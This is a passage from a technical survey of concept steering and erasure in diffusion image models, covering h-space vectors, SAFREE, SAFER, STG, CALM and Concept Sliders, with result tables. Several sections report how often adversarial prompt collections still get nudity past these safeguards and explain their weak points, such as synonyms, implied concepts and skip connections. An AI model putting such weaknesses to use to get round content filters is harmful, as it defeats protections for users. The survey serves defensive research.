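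The leading right singular vectors of $J_t$ are the directions with the largest effect on the noise estimate. With 32,768 inputs and 196,608 outputs, $J_t$ has about 6.4 billion entries, so the method never computes it in full. It starts with a random vector $v$, uses automatic differentiation to find $J_t^{\top}J_tv$, rescales the result and repeats. Each round turns the vector towards the direction with the largest effect. Keeping several vectors orthogonal to one another yields several directions at once, and masking the noise estimate restricts the search to one region, such as the eyes. The method found directions for opening or closing the eyes and for raising the eyebrows. These directions were computed from one face but produced similar changes in others.

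Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) studied the preceding map, from the noisy image $z_t$ to the U-Net's features, in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*. They used a pullback metric, which measures a small change in the noisy image by the size of the change it causes in the features. If $J$ is now the Jacobian of the features with respect to $z_t$, a small change $u$ in $z_t$ has squared length $u^{\top}J^{\top}Ju$. The directions in which this length grows fastest form a basis for editing, and moving $z_t$ itself along one of them edits the picture. The basis is local to one noisy image at one denoising step, so its directions are not yet concept directions that work for every image and step.

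*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) is another method of this kind and uses Asyrp's asymmetric update. A difficulty with all these methods is that someone has to look at each direction's effects and name it. Li and colleagues point out that an unsupervised search may well not find a direction for a safety-related concept. This is a serious problem for erasure, because the concept to remove is given in advance.

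When labelled images are available, the mean difference described in the previous section is enough to find a direction. Haas and colleagues used a classifier to score generated faces on 40 attributes, then took the difference between the mean activations of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces for each attribute. In h-space, the smile direction converged after a few labelled examples, while the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200.

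### Directions that carry other concepts along

Edits along the mean differences also substantially changed attributes other than the intended one. Haas and colleagues applied each edit to 100 random faces and measured how much it changed CLIP's scores for five attributes. They then subtracted from each direction its projection onto the other four and measured again.

| Edit | Effect on target | Largest side effect | Effect on target after projection | Largest side effect after projection |
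|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

Before the projection, the glasses direction changed apparent age about twice as much as it changed glasses, so subtracting it to erase glasses would mostly have changed how old people looked. After the projection, every edit affected its own attribute most. But the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, so making the vectors orthogonal did not make their effects independent. The projection also changes only the vector added to the activations. It removes nothing from the activations themselves, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could still draw glasses afterwards.

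To separate concepts, He and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on bottleneck activations in *CASL*. They then use 1,000 real images per concept to train a linear map from the autoencoder's features to a shift in h-space, with the same kind of CLIP loss as Asyrp. To steer, they keep only the few features with the largest weights for the concept. The shift depends on which of these features are already active in the image, so it varies from image to image.

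They score an edit by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, the ratio rose from 3.20 with Asyrp to 4.47, and a face-recognition measure of how well the edit preserved the person's identity rose from 0.24 to 0.57. The ratio rose less for a big nose (0.94 to 1.06), youth (1.69 to 1.82) and beards (1.74 to 2.16). All the ratios have large standard deviations, around 2 for smiling. He and colleagues present the intervention as a test of what the features do, not as an editing tool, and their models again generate only faces, churches or animals.

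### Suppressing unsafe content in Stable Diffusion

Li and colleagues took h-space from editing faces to suppressing nudity and violence in a general text-to-image model. Their method learns a vector for any concept that one can describe in a prompt. To learn "female", they generate 1,000 images from "a photo of a woman", add noise to them, and have the model estimate that noise while it receives only the prompt "a photo of a person". A vector $c$, added to the bottleneck activations, is the only thing that training can change:

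$$c^*=\arg\min_c\sum\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{+},t,y^{-},c)\big\|^2$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is a noised image of a woman and $y^{-}$ is the prompt without the gender. $c$ can reduce the error by supplying the missing gender, but also by supplying anything else that the pictures of women have in common, such as longer hair or a style of dress. After 10,000 training steps, the same vector is used at every denoising step.

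To remove nudity, Li and colleagues learned an "anti-sexual" vector, which they found more effective than learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it. They generated images from "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, then trained the vector to reconstruct those images without the negative prompt. The vector moves the image towards what Stable Diffusion generates when steered away from sexual content, often clothes.

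If sexual content corresponded to a single direction with a fixed effect, subtracting the vector learned for it should have worked about as well as adding the vector learned for the opposite concept. Subtracting worked less well, which is weak evidence against this hypothesis, though the two vectors also came from different training images. The result also means that the method suppresses nudity by adding something else to the image, not by removing a nudity component from the activations.

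A single vector for "safety" was hard to train, and vectors for abstract concepts such as hate lowered image quality too much. The final version therefore adds the "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence" vectors together. Li and colleagues generated five images for each I2P prompt to test it, and counted an image as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. They also combined it with Safe Latent Diffusion and with ESD, a method that retrains the model's weights to erase a concept.

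| Model | All I2P prompts: without vector → with it | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 41% → 27% | 38% → 22% | 44% → 30% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 20% → 16% | 15% → 9% | 21% → 16% |
| ESD | 32% → 27% | 18% → 13% | 41% → 30% |

On its own, the vector reduced the number of flagged images by about a third, less than Safe Latent Diffusion did, but it degraded other images less. FID on COCO captions rose from 14.09 to 15.98, compared with 19.35 for Safe Latent Diffusion, and the CLIP score fell from 31.33 to 31.03, compared with 30.41.

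When the vector was the only defence, the classifiers still flagged more than one in five images from the sexual prompts. Even allowing for some false positives, the vector made the concept less frequent but fell well short of removing it. I2P is also not an adversarial test. The vector may be more useful for enforcing what a user has already asked for. Stable Diffusion often ignores phrases such as "no violence". On 200 prompts with such phrases, adding the matching vector reduced the rate of sexual content from 43% to 26% and the rate of violence from 46% to 32%.

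### Routes around the bottleneck

Even after a perfect edit to h-space, information could still reach the image through the U-Net's skip connections, which bypass the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues swapped all the bottleneck activations between two generated images and kept each image's noise the same. Features such as gender were swapped, but the backgrounds were not, since background information can pass through the skip connections. Li and colleagues ignore these connections for simplicity, citing earlier work that found them less important for high-level content.

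Intervening only at the bottleneck is reasonable for editing, but not for erasure. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt also enters through cross-attention layers after the bottleneck, where a request for nudity can still affect the image. In Schaerf's layer-swapping experiments, the middle layer also wasn't the most important one in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Diffusion transformers have no h-space, but steering with a direction doesn't require a narrow layer. Zaleska and colleagues steered the self-attention layers of FLUX. Wang and colleagues treat the choice of layer as a setting to tune, and in their U-Nets they typically use the last block before the bottleneck.

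NA-RFM learns a steering vector from labelled pictures of a target and of other things, with a little noise added. It trains a classifier on the network's activations and finds the directions in which small changes to the activations most affect the classifier's output. It then reweights the activations to emphasise those directions, and repeats the process. The steering vector is a weighted average of up to five of the most influential directions, scaled to length 1. The sampler adds this vector to the activations at intermediate and low noise levels. At high noise levels, where noised photographs reveal little about the class, the sampler instead corrects the image, using the means and principal components of the target pictures and of the whole dataset.

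On CIFAR-10, using a model that generates images from ten classes but has no input for choosing one, this method produced the intended class 96.6% of the time. A method that computes a classifier's gradient at every step reached 77.1% and took 16 times as long, and a classifier trained on noisy images reached 86.0%. The 96.6% result combines the steering vector with the high-noise correction, so the vector alone may account for only part of it. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, and to depth of field in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The main tests measured how often steering made the model generate a chosen class and did not test whether it could prevent the model from generating one.

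## Directions in prompt embeddings and projection away from unsafe concepts

A single edit to the prompt embedding affects every cross-attention layer, including those after the U-Net's bottleneck. The method doesn't need a bottleneck, so it can also work on diffusion transformers. However, the unwanted concept has to be recognisable in the text encoder's vectors, before denoising begins.

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds a subspace from phrases that name the unwanted concept and projects selected tokens of the prompt away from that subspace. The method assumes that the phrases cover the concept and that the concept enters the prompt through identifiable tokens. Several later papers use it as a baseline.

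### How SAFREE filters a prompt

The user lists $K$ phrases for the concept, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix $C$. The columns span the unsafe subspace, and

$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

projects any vector onto it. (The inverse is there because the phrases' vectors are not orthogonal to one another.)

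To find the responsible tokens, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time. Let $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ be the average of the prompt's token vectors without token $i$. Its distance from the unsafe subspace is

$$d_i=\big\|(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\|$$

If the rest of the prompt is unusually far from the subspace once token $i$ is gone, that token was probably pulling the prompt towards it. SAFREE flags token $i$ when $d_i$ is more than $1+\alpha$ times the average distance for the other tokens, with $\alpha=0.01$. It then replaces each flagged vector $p_i$ with

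$$p_i^{\text{proj}}=P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p_i$$

and leaves the other tokens alone. The factor $I-P_C$ removes the unsafe component. $P_I$ has the same form as $P_C$, but its columns are the averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, so it moves the result back into the space that the prompt itself spans. Yoon and colleagues want to avoid vectors that no longer fit the rest of the sentence.

The number of denoising steps that use the filtered embedding depends on how much the projection changes the prompt:

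$$t'=\gamma\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p^{\text{proj}})\big),\qquad \gamma=10$$

SAFREE rounds $t'$ to a whole number, applies the filtered embedding for that many steps, and uses the original embedding for the rest. This is meant to filter harmless prompts less, but $t'$ varies little. Since $1-\cos$ lies between 0 and 2, $t'$ lies between 5 and 8.8, so every prompt with a flagged token gets between five and nine filtered steps. If the count runs from the start of sampling, as the paper's notation suggests, the filter covers the steps that determine the composition.

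Suppose embeddings have three coordinates and the unsafe subspace is the line along $c=(1,0,0)$. In the prompt "nude statue", the embedding of "nude" is $p_1=(4,2,0)$ and that of "statue" is $p_2=(0,3,3)$. Removing "nude" leaves $p_2$, which is 4.24 from the line. Removing "statue" leaves $p_1$, which is 2 from the line. SAFREE flags "nude" but not "statue", because 4.24 is more than 1.01 × 2.

Removing the component of "nude" along $c$ gives $(0,2,0)$. This vector lies outside the span of the prompt's two vectors, so $P_I$ replaces it with the nearest vector in that span, $(0.44,1.11,0.89)$. The unsafe component falls from 4 to 0.44. Over both tokens, the cosine similarity of the old and new embeddings is 0.79, which gives $t'=5.51$ and six filtered steps. Projecting with $P_I$ can restore part of the unsafe component, although Yoon and colleagues describe the projected tokens as orthogonal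 to the unsafe subspace.

SAFREE also edits the denoising network's features. It compares the Fourier transforms of the features produced with the original and filtered prompt embeddings. Low-frequency components carry broad shapes and colours, and SAFREE scales down those that are larger with the filtered embedding.

### What SAFREE removes

Yoon and colleagues tested nudity removal on I2P and on four collections of adversarial prompts, most of which come from automated searches for wording that gets past safeguards. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced nudity. It includes MACE, which fine-tunes the cross-attention weights, for comparison.

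| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 11.5% | 74.2% | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| MACE | 2.3% | 14.6% | 7.6% | 18.3% | 17.6% |

SAFREE lowered the CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions only from 31.3 to 31.1, while MACE lowered it to 29.4. However, more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced unsafe images with SAFREE.

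The ablation suggests that finding the tokens matters more for safety than projecting them. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged tokens with an empty embedding, 43.0% of the P4D prompts and 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded. When they projected the tokens instead, without the method's other parts, 41.7% and 59.7% succeeded. Projection gave better image quality, with an FID of 36.5 compared with 37.6.

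SAFREE also works on newer models, though unevenly. On Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer, it reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion attack prompts from 52.8% to 16.5%, but reduced the rate for Ring-A-Bell prompts only from 64.6% to 43.0%. In a test of removing Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o picked the artist of each image from five candidates. SAFREE lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Van Gogh prompts from 95% to 35%, still above the 20% expected by chance, and on the other artists from 95% to 85%.

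SAFREE did much worse in tests by other researchers, so the 11.4% in the table does not hold across evaluations. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on what appear to be the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts. SAFREE prevented nudity in 36% of cases and Safe Latent Diffusion in 76%, which reverses the ranking in the table. The loss on COCO captions was also larger, with SAFREE lowering the CLIP score from 31.96 to 30.27. The two groups may have used different strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion or different thresholds for the nudity detector.

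### Synonyms and implied concepts

SAFREE defines a concept only by its list of phrases. A prompt for "Starry Night" doesn't mention Van Gogh, yet Stable Diffusion draws it in his style. The denoising network could have learned this association directly from captioned pictures. If so, the vectors for "Starry Night" need not be close to those for "Van Gogh", and projecting out the painter's name would leave the style in place. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that more implicit prompts can still bypass SAFREE.

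*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAFER, a method that learns a concept's subspace from pictures. It starts with textual inversion, which adds an invented word to the text encoder's vocabulary and adjusts the word's vector until the model can reconstruct a reference picture from prompts containing the word. SAFER then puts the word into many prompts, encodes them, and takes the first singular vector $u_1$ of the resulting embeddings, which is the direction that accounts for more of their total squared length than any other. Projecting out $u_1$ removes what the prompts most have in common, which should include the style but may also include wording such as "a painting of".

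A painter's work varies, so SAFER expands the subspace with more reference pictures. It compares each new picture with the first in the feature space of a vision network. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, SAFER computes a direction $u_2$ for the new picture in the same way and multiplies the projections:

$$P=(I-u_1u_1^{\top})(I-u_2u_2^{\top})$$

It finally merges $P$ into the cross-attention weights, so users can't switch it off with a setting.

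The expansion has two weaknesses. The similarity threshold excludes the pictures that differ most from the first, even though they would add the most variety. The product of projections also doesn't remove the whole subspace unless the directions are orthogonal. Directions from one painter's works probably overlap. With $u_1=(1,0)$ and $u_2=(0.6,0.8)$, the product turns $(5,0)$ into $(0,-2.4)$, which still has a component of −1.92 along $u_2$. Projecting out the span of both directions would leave zero.

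Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested whether expansion helps by erasing Monet's style in three ways. A subspace built from prompts with Monet's name worked when the prompt used only his name, but failed when it referred to his water lilies or to *Impression, Sunrise*. A subspace learned from one *Water Lilies* painting removed the style for the water-lily prompt but left traces of it for *Impression, Sunrise*. Expanding the subspace with several other Monet paintings removed those traces too. The evidence is example images, without scores. If *Impression, Sunrise* was one of the added paintings, the last result would show only that the method works for a painting used to build the subspace.

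Chen, Zhu and colleagues erased ten object classes, one at a time. After each erasure, they used CLIP to classify images generated from the class name, from three synonyms (such as "jet", "aircraft" and "plane" for "airplane"), and from the names of the other nine classes. The table gives averages over the ten classes. UCE rewrites the cross-attention weights with a closed-form formula.

| Method | Erased class, by name | Erased class, by synonym | Other classes |
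|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 84.1% | 67.4% | 98.5% |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| SAFER | 8.2% | 8.0% | 91.1% |

UCE can be much less effective when a prompt uses a synonym of the erased word. After it erased "automobile", CLIP recognised a car in 4.7% of images generated from that word but in 37.3% of images generated from its synonyms. SAFER closed this gap but did more damage to other classes. Erasing "cat" reduced accuracy on the other nine classes to 86.4%.

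Style erasure had a similar side effect. When Van Gogh's style was erased, a score for similarity to real works in the same style fell from 0.89 to 0.30 for Van Gogh, but it also fell from 0.68 to 0.48 for the other artists. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe the effect on other styles as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. When Monet's style was erased, the other artists' score fell much less, from 0.72 to 0.68.

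In a nudity-removal test on selected I2P prompts, SAFER reduced the number of detected body parts from 376 to 22. Sixteen of the 22 were armpits, bellies or feet.

### Concepts spread across the whole prompt

Even when a word names the concept openly, its meaning spreads to the vectors of other tokens. The text encoder computes each token's vector in the context of others, so in "a nude woman" the vector for "woman" can encode nudity. As the paper defines it, SAFREE's masking step drops a token's vector after encoding, so whatever that token contributed to its neighbours' vectors remains.

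SAFREE's threshold is also relative to the other tokens, so it picks out the tokens most associated with the unsafe concept without checking whether the prompt as a whole is unsafe. If every token carries an equal share of the concept, leaving out any one of them gives about the same distance. When all the distances are exactly 2, for example, the threshold is 2.02 and SAFREE flags nothing, however close the whole prompt is to the unsafe subspace. In a harmless prompt, a token can pass the threshold just because its distance is slightly above average.

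In *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) shift the whole prompt embedding, so they don't have to choose tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this embedding has 77 token positions with 768 numbers each. Their method adds one learned vector $d$ of the same size, multiplied by a strength $\beta$.

They first tried the simplest direction, the embedding of "a person wearing clothes" minus that of "a person". It affected nudity but also changed much else in the picture. They then trained $d$ against the model's own noise estimates. For a base prompt $c$ such as "an image of nudity" and an unwanted concept $c_o$ such as "nude", training minimises

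$$\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c+d)-\Big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-w\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_o)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2$$

The expression in large brackets is classifier-free guidance in reverse, which steers away from $c_o$ with strength $w$. Adding $d$ to the prompt should therefore have the same effect as steering away from nudity.

Training all 59,136 entries of $d$ freely often produced warped images, so Li, Chen and colleagues restricted it to rank one, $d=BA$, where $B$ has one number per position and $A$ is a single vector of length 768. Every token then moves along the same line, by an amount that depends on its position, not the word there. The method applies the same shift to every prompt, whether it describes a bridge or a nude. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't define a region or check whether an embedding is inside one.

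To suppress unsafe content in general, they trained a single vector against about twenty concepts, including hate and drug use. On I2P, this reduced the share of images flagged by NudeNet or Q16 from 40% to 12%, close to the level where Q16's false positives make further differences hard to interpret. With the bottleneck vectors from the previous section, the share was 29% on the same test. The prompt embedding seems to be a better place to steer than h-space, although the training procedures also differ.

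Against the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, classifiers still flagged 31.6% of images, compared with 96.8% for Safe Latent Diffusion. For the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, Yoon and colleagues reported 57% and Na and colleagues apparently 24%, so these figures shouldn't be compared across papers. Harmless images got only slightly worse on average. FID on COCO captions rose from 14.30 to 15.13, and the CLIP score fell from 0.263 to 0.259.

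The vector also worked on top of other safeguards. Adding it to the retrained model ESD reduced the share of images flagged from 18% to 3%. A learned vector may have an advantage on such models, since *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that guidance from a written description of the concept works poorly on them unless a learned embedding replaces the description.

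### Correcting the embedding while the image forms

An image can contain an unsafe concept that nothing in the prompt suggests. Li, Chen and colleagues give the example of "a beautiful woman", for which Stable Diffusion may generate a nude. A text-only filter would have to either always block the phrase or always allow it, although only some of the resulting images are a problem.

Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), from Na and colleagues, uses the unfinished image to decide. At each denoising step, a safety function $g$ scores the provisional clean image $\hat x_0$, and the method calculates how the score would change with each entry of the prompt embedding $c$. It then takes a step of size $\rho$ in the direction that raises the score fastest:

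$$c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\,g\big(\hat x_0(z_t,c)\big)$$

For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. For violence, it is minus the CLIP similarity between the image and a text about violence. If the score is already good enough, STG skips the update. STG uses no fixed concept direction, because the gradient depends on the prompt, the starting noise and the step. It also doesn't require identifying which token is responsible for the unsafe content.

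Na and colleagues also tried using the same gradient to change the noisy image itself, but this gave worse images on COCO captions, with an FID of 26.90 compared with 22.00 for STG and 23.22 for the unmodified model. They argue that a detector's score only roughly approximates the probability that an image is safe, so following it directly can push the image into a state the model would never produce. Changing the prompt embedding instead limits the changes in the image to those that some embedding could cause.

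On the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, STG prevented nudity 79% to 92% of the time, depending on its settings, compared with 8% for the unmodified model. NudeNet both guided the images and scored them, which makes this result less impressive. If NudeNet misclassifies a nude image as safe, STG does not correct it and the evaluation counts it as a success.

The tests on style and violence are more independent, since CLIP guided the images and GPT-4o judged them. With STG, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% to 30% on Van Gogh images and from 89% to 85% on other artists. SAFREE reduced these figures to 45% and 75%, so STG removed more of Van Gogh's style and preserved other artists' styles better. On violent Ring-A-Bell prompts, STG's strongest setting raised the share of safe images from 11% to 70% on FLUX and from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3.

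STG is also slow and uses a lot of memory, because it has to differentiate through the denoising network. A batch of four images took 24 to 51 seconds instead of 16, and memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or to 23 with half-precision numbers.

### Harmless prompts close to harmful ones

A filter can also fail by changing harmless prompts. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, examined this for projections like SAFREE's. They collected 30 unsafe phrases in each of seven categories, such as violence, self-harm and hate, and trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe phrases from general harmless ones by their text embeddings. It correctly flagged 94.5% of unsafe phrases that weren't in its training data. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless phrases, but 27.0% of harmless phrases on related subjects such as combat sports, historical conflict and medical emergencies.

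These percentages describe a classifier, not a projection, so Park, Lee and Shim also projected embeddings out of a subspace built from all the unsafe phrases together. They measured how similar each embedding remained to the original and how many of its ten nearest neighbours it kept. Unsafe phrases changed most, followed by related harmless phrases and then general harmless ones. The damage increased with the size of the subspace.

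A smaller subspace misses too much. One built from six of the categories covered the seventh much less well than the six, and adding dimensions didn't close the gap. The 210 unsafe phrases had an effective rank of 187, which means they spread over about 187 directions out of a possible 210. Even within a single category, subspaces built from two different small samples of phrases pointed in quite different directions. Harmless categories behaved the same way, so this may largely be a general property of text embeddings.

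SAFREE's main tests concern only nudity. For that narrower use, the instability within a category is more relevant than the results for seven pooled categories, because a user's list of phrases for nudity is likely to be short.

CALM, the method that Park, Lee and Shim propose instead, pairs every unsafe phrase with a matched harmless one. A category becomes active only if the prompt is closer to some of its unsafe phrases than to their harmless partners. For each active category, a vector $q$ of length 1 points from the harmless phrases towards the unsafe ones. CALM changes a token vector $h$ only if $q\cdot h+m>0$, where $m$ is a small margin, and with one active category the change is

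$$h\leftarrow h-(q\cdot h+m)\,q$$

This projects out $q$ and moves the token slightly further towards the harmless side. It leaves tokens already far enough on that side unchanged, whereas an ordinary projection would change them too. Among edits with the same number of dimensions, the paired directions preserved harmless embeddings better than a plain unsafe subspace, and applying them only to active categories helped further.

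The *InGuard* (2026) system, from a team at Alibaba, replaces SAFREE's hard threshold with a gradual one that blends risky tokens towards a safe subspace. Its benchmark includes harmless prompts deliberately close to forbidden ones. For example, the policy forbids the cartoon character Doraemon but allows his friend Nobita and "a round blue robot animal without ears". Without any safeguard, five current models produced risky images for at most 3.2% of the prompts in any harmless category, so changing these prompts would prevent very few risky images.

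*InGuard* combines the embedding edit with a classifier that first rejects prompts it classifies as clearly unsafe, and a detector that checks the unfinished image and stops generation if the edit has failed. Together, the three parts reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% and disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a conventional pair of prompt and image classifiers.

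## Sliders as directions in the model's weights

Edits to h-space or to the prompt embedding change numbers the model computes for a particular picture, while changing the model's weights affects every picture. Suppose $\Delta W$ is a fixed change to the weights $W_0$, and the user chooses a scale $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ varies, the weights $W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W$ move along a straight line, so $\Delta W$ is also a direction, but in a much larger space.

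In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained directions in the model's weights for attributes such as age, hair and weather. A positive scale strengthens the attribute, and a negative scale is supposed to produce its opposite. This suggests that training a slider for a concept and using a negative scale could be a simple way to erase the concept.

### How a slider learns its direction

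A slider for age needs three prompts: a target $c_t$ ("person"), an attribute to raise $c_+$ ("old person") and an attribute to lower $c_-$ ("young person"). The original model estimates the noise for each prompt. Training then adjusts the weight change until the edited model's estimate for "person" matches

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_t)+\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_+)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_-)\big]$$

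where $\eta$ sets the strength. The bracket resembles the one in classifier-free guidance, with the opposite attribute in place of the empty prompt, but the slider stores an approximation of the difference in the weights and needs no extra passes through the network.

A single pair of prompts can bring in other attributes. If the model tends to draw old people as men, the difference between "old person" and "young person" includes some maleness. Gandikota and colleagues therefore list concepts $p$ to preserve, and put each one into both prompts of a pair:

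$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_t)+\eta\sum_p\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,(c_+,p))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,(c_-,p))\big]$$

Suppose the plain difference is $(1,0.6)$, where the first coordinate is age and the second is maleness. "Old woman" minus "young woman" and "old man" minus "young man" might both give $(1,0)$. Their sum is then $(2,0)$, which contains no maleness. The formula removes gender from the target but doesn't directly penalise changes in gender, and it does nothing about unlisted attributes.

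The weight change is a LoRA, $\Delta W=BA$, with a small rank, so in each edited layer it responds to only a few input features and can add output in only a few directions. This should make the edit more precise, because a full-rank change has many more ways to match the target on the training examples, and many of them would also alter how the network handles other inputs.

Gandikota and colleagues tested both parts of the method by removing each in turn from an age slider and generating 2,500 images. The change in CLIP score measures how much more closely the images match a description of the edit.

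| Version of the slider | Change in CLIP score | LPIPS from original | Images with changed race or gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Without preserved concepts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 36% |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 19% |

The low-rank limit and the preserved concepts both helped. Removing the limit changed the pictures most overall, while removing the preserved concepts changed race or gender most often. A small rank restricts how many directions the edit can use, but not which ones. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that low-rank training finds the minimal subspace for a concept, but this test can't support a claim that strong. It compares a low-rank edit with a full-rank one for a single attribute and doesn't show how the result depends on the rank.

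The full slider also did better than Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that changes the cross-attention maps. For age, Prompt-to-Prompt raised the CLIP score by only 1.10 and changed race or gender in 33% of images. For making cars rusty, the two methods raised the CLIP score by almost the same amount (7.60 for the slider and 7.67 for Prompt-to-Prompt), but the slider changed the rest of the picture much less, with an LPIPS of 0.09 compared with 0.25.

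Sliders can also learn from pairs of images, which is useful for attributes that are hard to describe. The model learns to denoise the "before" image with the slider at a negative scale and the "after" image with it at a positive scale. A slider for eye size increased the average eye area to 2.75 times the original, close to the 2.84 times in the training pairs. Text sliders have a training target only for the positive direction, so using one at a negative scale relies on extrapolation.

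### A straight line in the weights can be a curve in the picture

In the first layer that a slider changes, the output for an input $x$ is $W_0x+\alpha BAx$, which does move along a straight line as $\alpha$ changes. The next edited layer receives an input that already depends on $\alpha$ and multiplies it by weights that also depend on $\alpha$. The result contains terms in $\alpha^2$, and later layers add higher powers and other non-linear effects. For a fixed noisy latent and prompt, one can write the noise estimate as

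$$\epsilon(\alpha)=\epsilon(0)+\alpha g+\tfrac12\alpha^2 h+\dots$$

Changing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the first-order effect $g$ but not the second-order effect $h$, so a slider behaves symmetrically only while $\alpha$ is small enough for $g$ to dominate.

Attention can make the difference large. Suppose a patch's query and the key for the word "old" are single numbers, that a slider shifts both from 1 to $1+\alpha$, and that the only other token has a score of 0. The score for "old" is then $(1+\alpha)^2$, and its attention weight is 0.73 with the slider off, 0.98 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.50 at $\alpha=-1$. Moving the slider further backwards brings the word's influence back, with a weight of 0.73 at $\alpha=-2$ and 0.98 at $\alpha=-3$. Real sliders change long vectors in many layers and are unlikely to behave this neatly, but the method does not rule out such a reversal.

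The sampler is another source of curvature, because each denoising step starts from the output of the previous one. Gandikota and colleagues write that raising $\alpha$ after training has the same effect as retraining with a larger $\eta$. The expansion supports this only for small changes.

The same caution applies to combining sliders, because their weight changes add up but the network's response also includes terms that depend on the scales of two sliders together. Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50 sliders with good results in their example images, which suggests these interactions are often tolerable at the scales they used.

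### Range, symmetry and breakdown

Gandikota and colleagues ran 15 sliders at 12 scales each. Attributes with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap, produced roughly symmetric changes in CLIP score. Attributes that are hard to negate, such as glasses, had little range on the negative side. This may be partly because most pictures of "a person" contain no glasses, so a negative scale has little to remove. A test of erasure would have to start from a prompt that includes glasses.

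Large scales eventually damage the picture. To delay this, Gandikota and colleagues leave the slider off during the early denoising steps, so the original model determines the composition. Turning the slider on after about 15% to 25% of the noise schedule gave the best balance between a strong edit and a stable picture. Starting late also weakens the edit, and in erasure it could let an unwanted concept take shape before the slider turns on.

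*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice of scale more closely and introduces a method that needs no training. At each step after the first 15 of 50, the method computes noise estimates for the base, positive and negative prompts, then adds a multiple of the difference between the positive and negative estimates to the base estimate. Generating an image takes 9.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 for a trained slider, but the method avoids a 22-minute training run for each concept. Because the direction is not stored in the weights, the method also works on models with a different architecture.

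For a given latent, the noise estimate in this method is exactly linear in the scale. Yet Ezra and colleagues found that equal steps in scale changed the picture unevenly, with some steps causing jumps and others almost no change. So repeated denoising can make the picture respond nonlinearly to the scale even when the weights don't change.

They also criticise the change in CLIP score as a measure of slider quality. A slider that makes one abrupt jump and then does nothing can score better than one that changes the picture gradually. Instead, they measure three properties:

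- Range is how much the image's CLIP similarity to the positive and negative prompts changes between the two ends of the slider.
- Smoothness is the standard deviation of the steps in CLIP similarity from one scale to the next, so lower is better.
- Preservation is the average LPIPS distance from the unedited image, so again lower is better.

The table gives averages over ten attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method in the third row applies the same contrast between prompts to the prompt embedding instead of the noise estimate.

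| Method | Range | Smoothness | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 2.54 | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| FreeSliders | 2.85 | 0.283 | 0.018 |
| Contrast in the prompt embedding | 0.93 | 0.285 | 0.019 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.57 | 0.257 | 0.125 |

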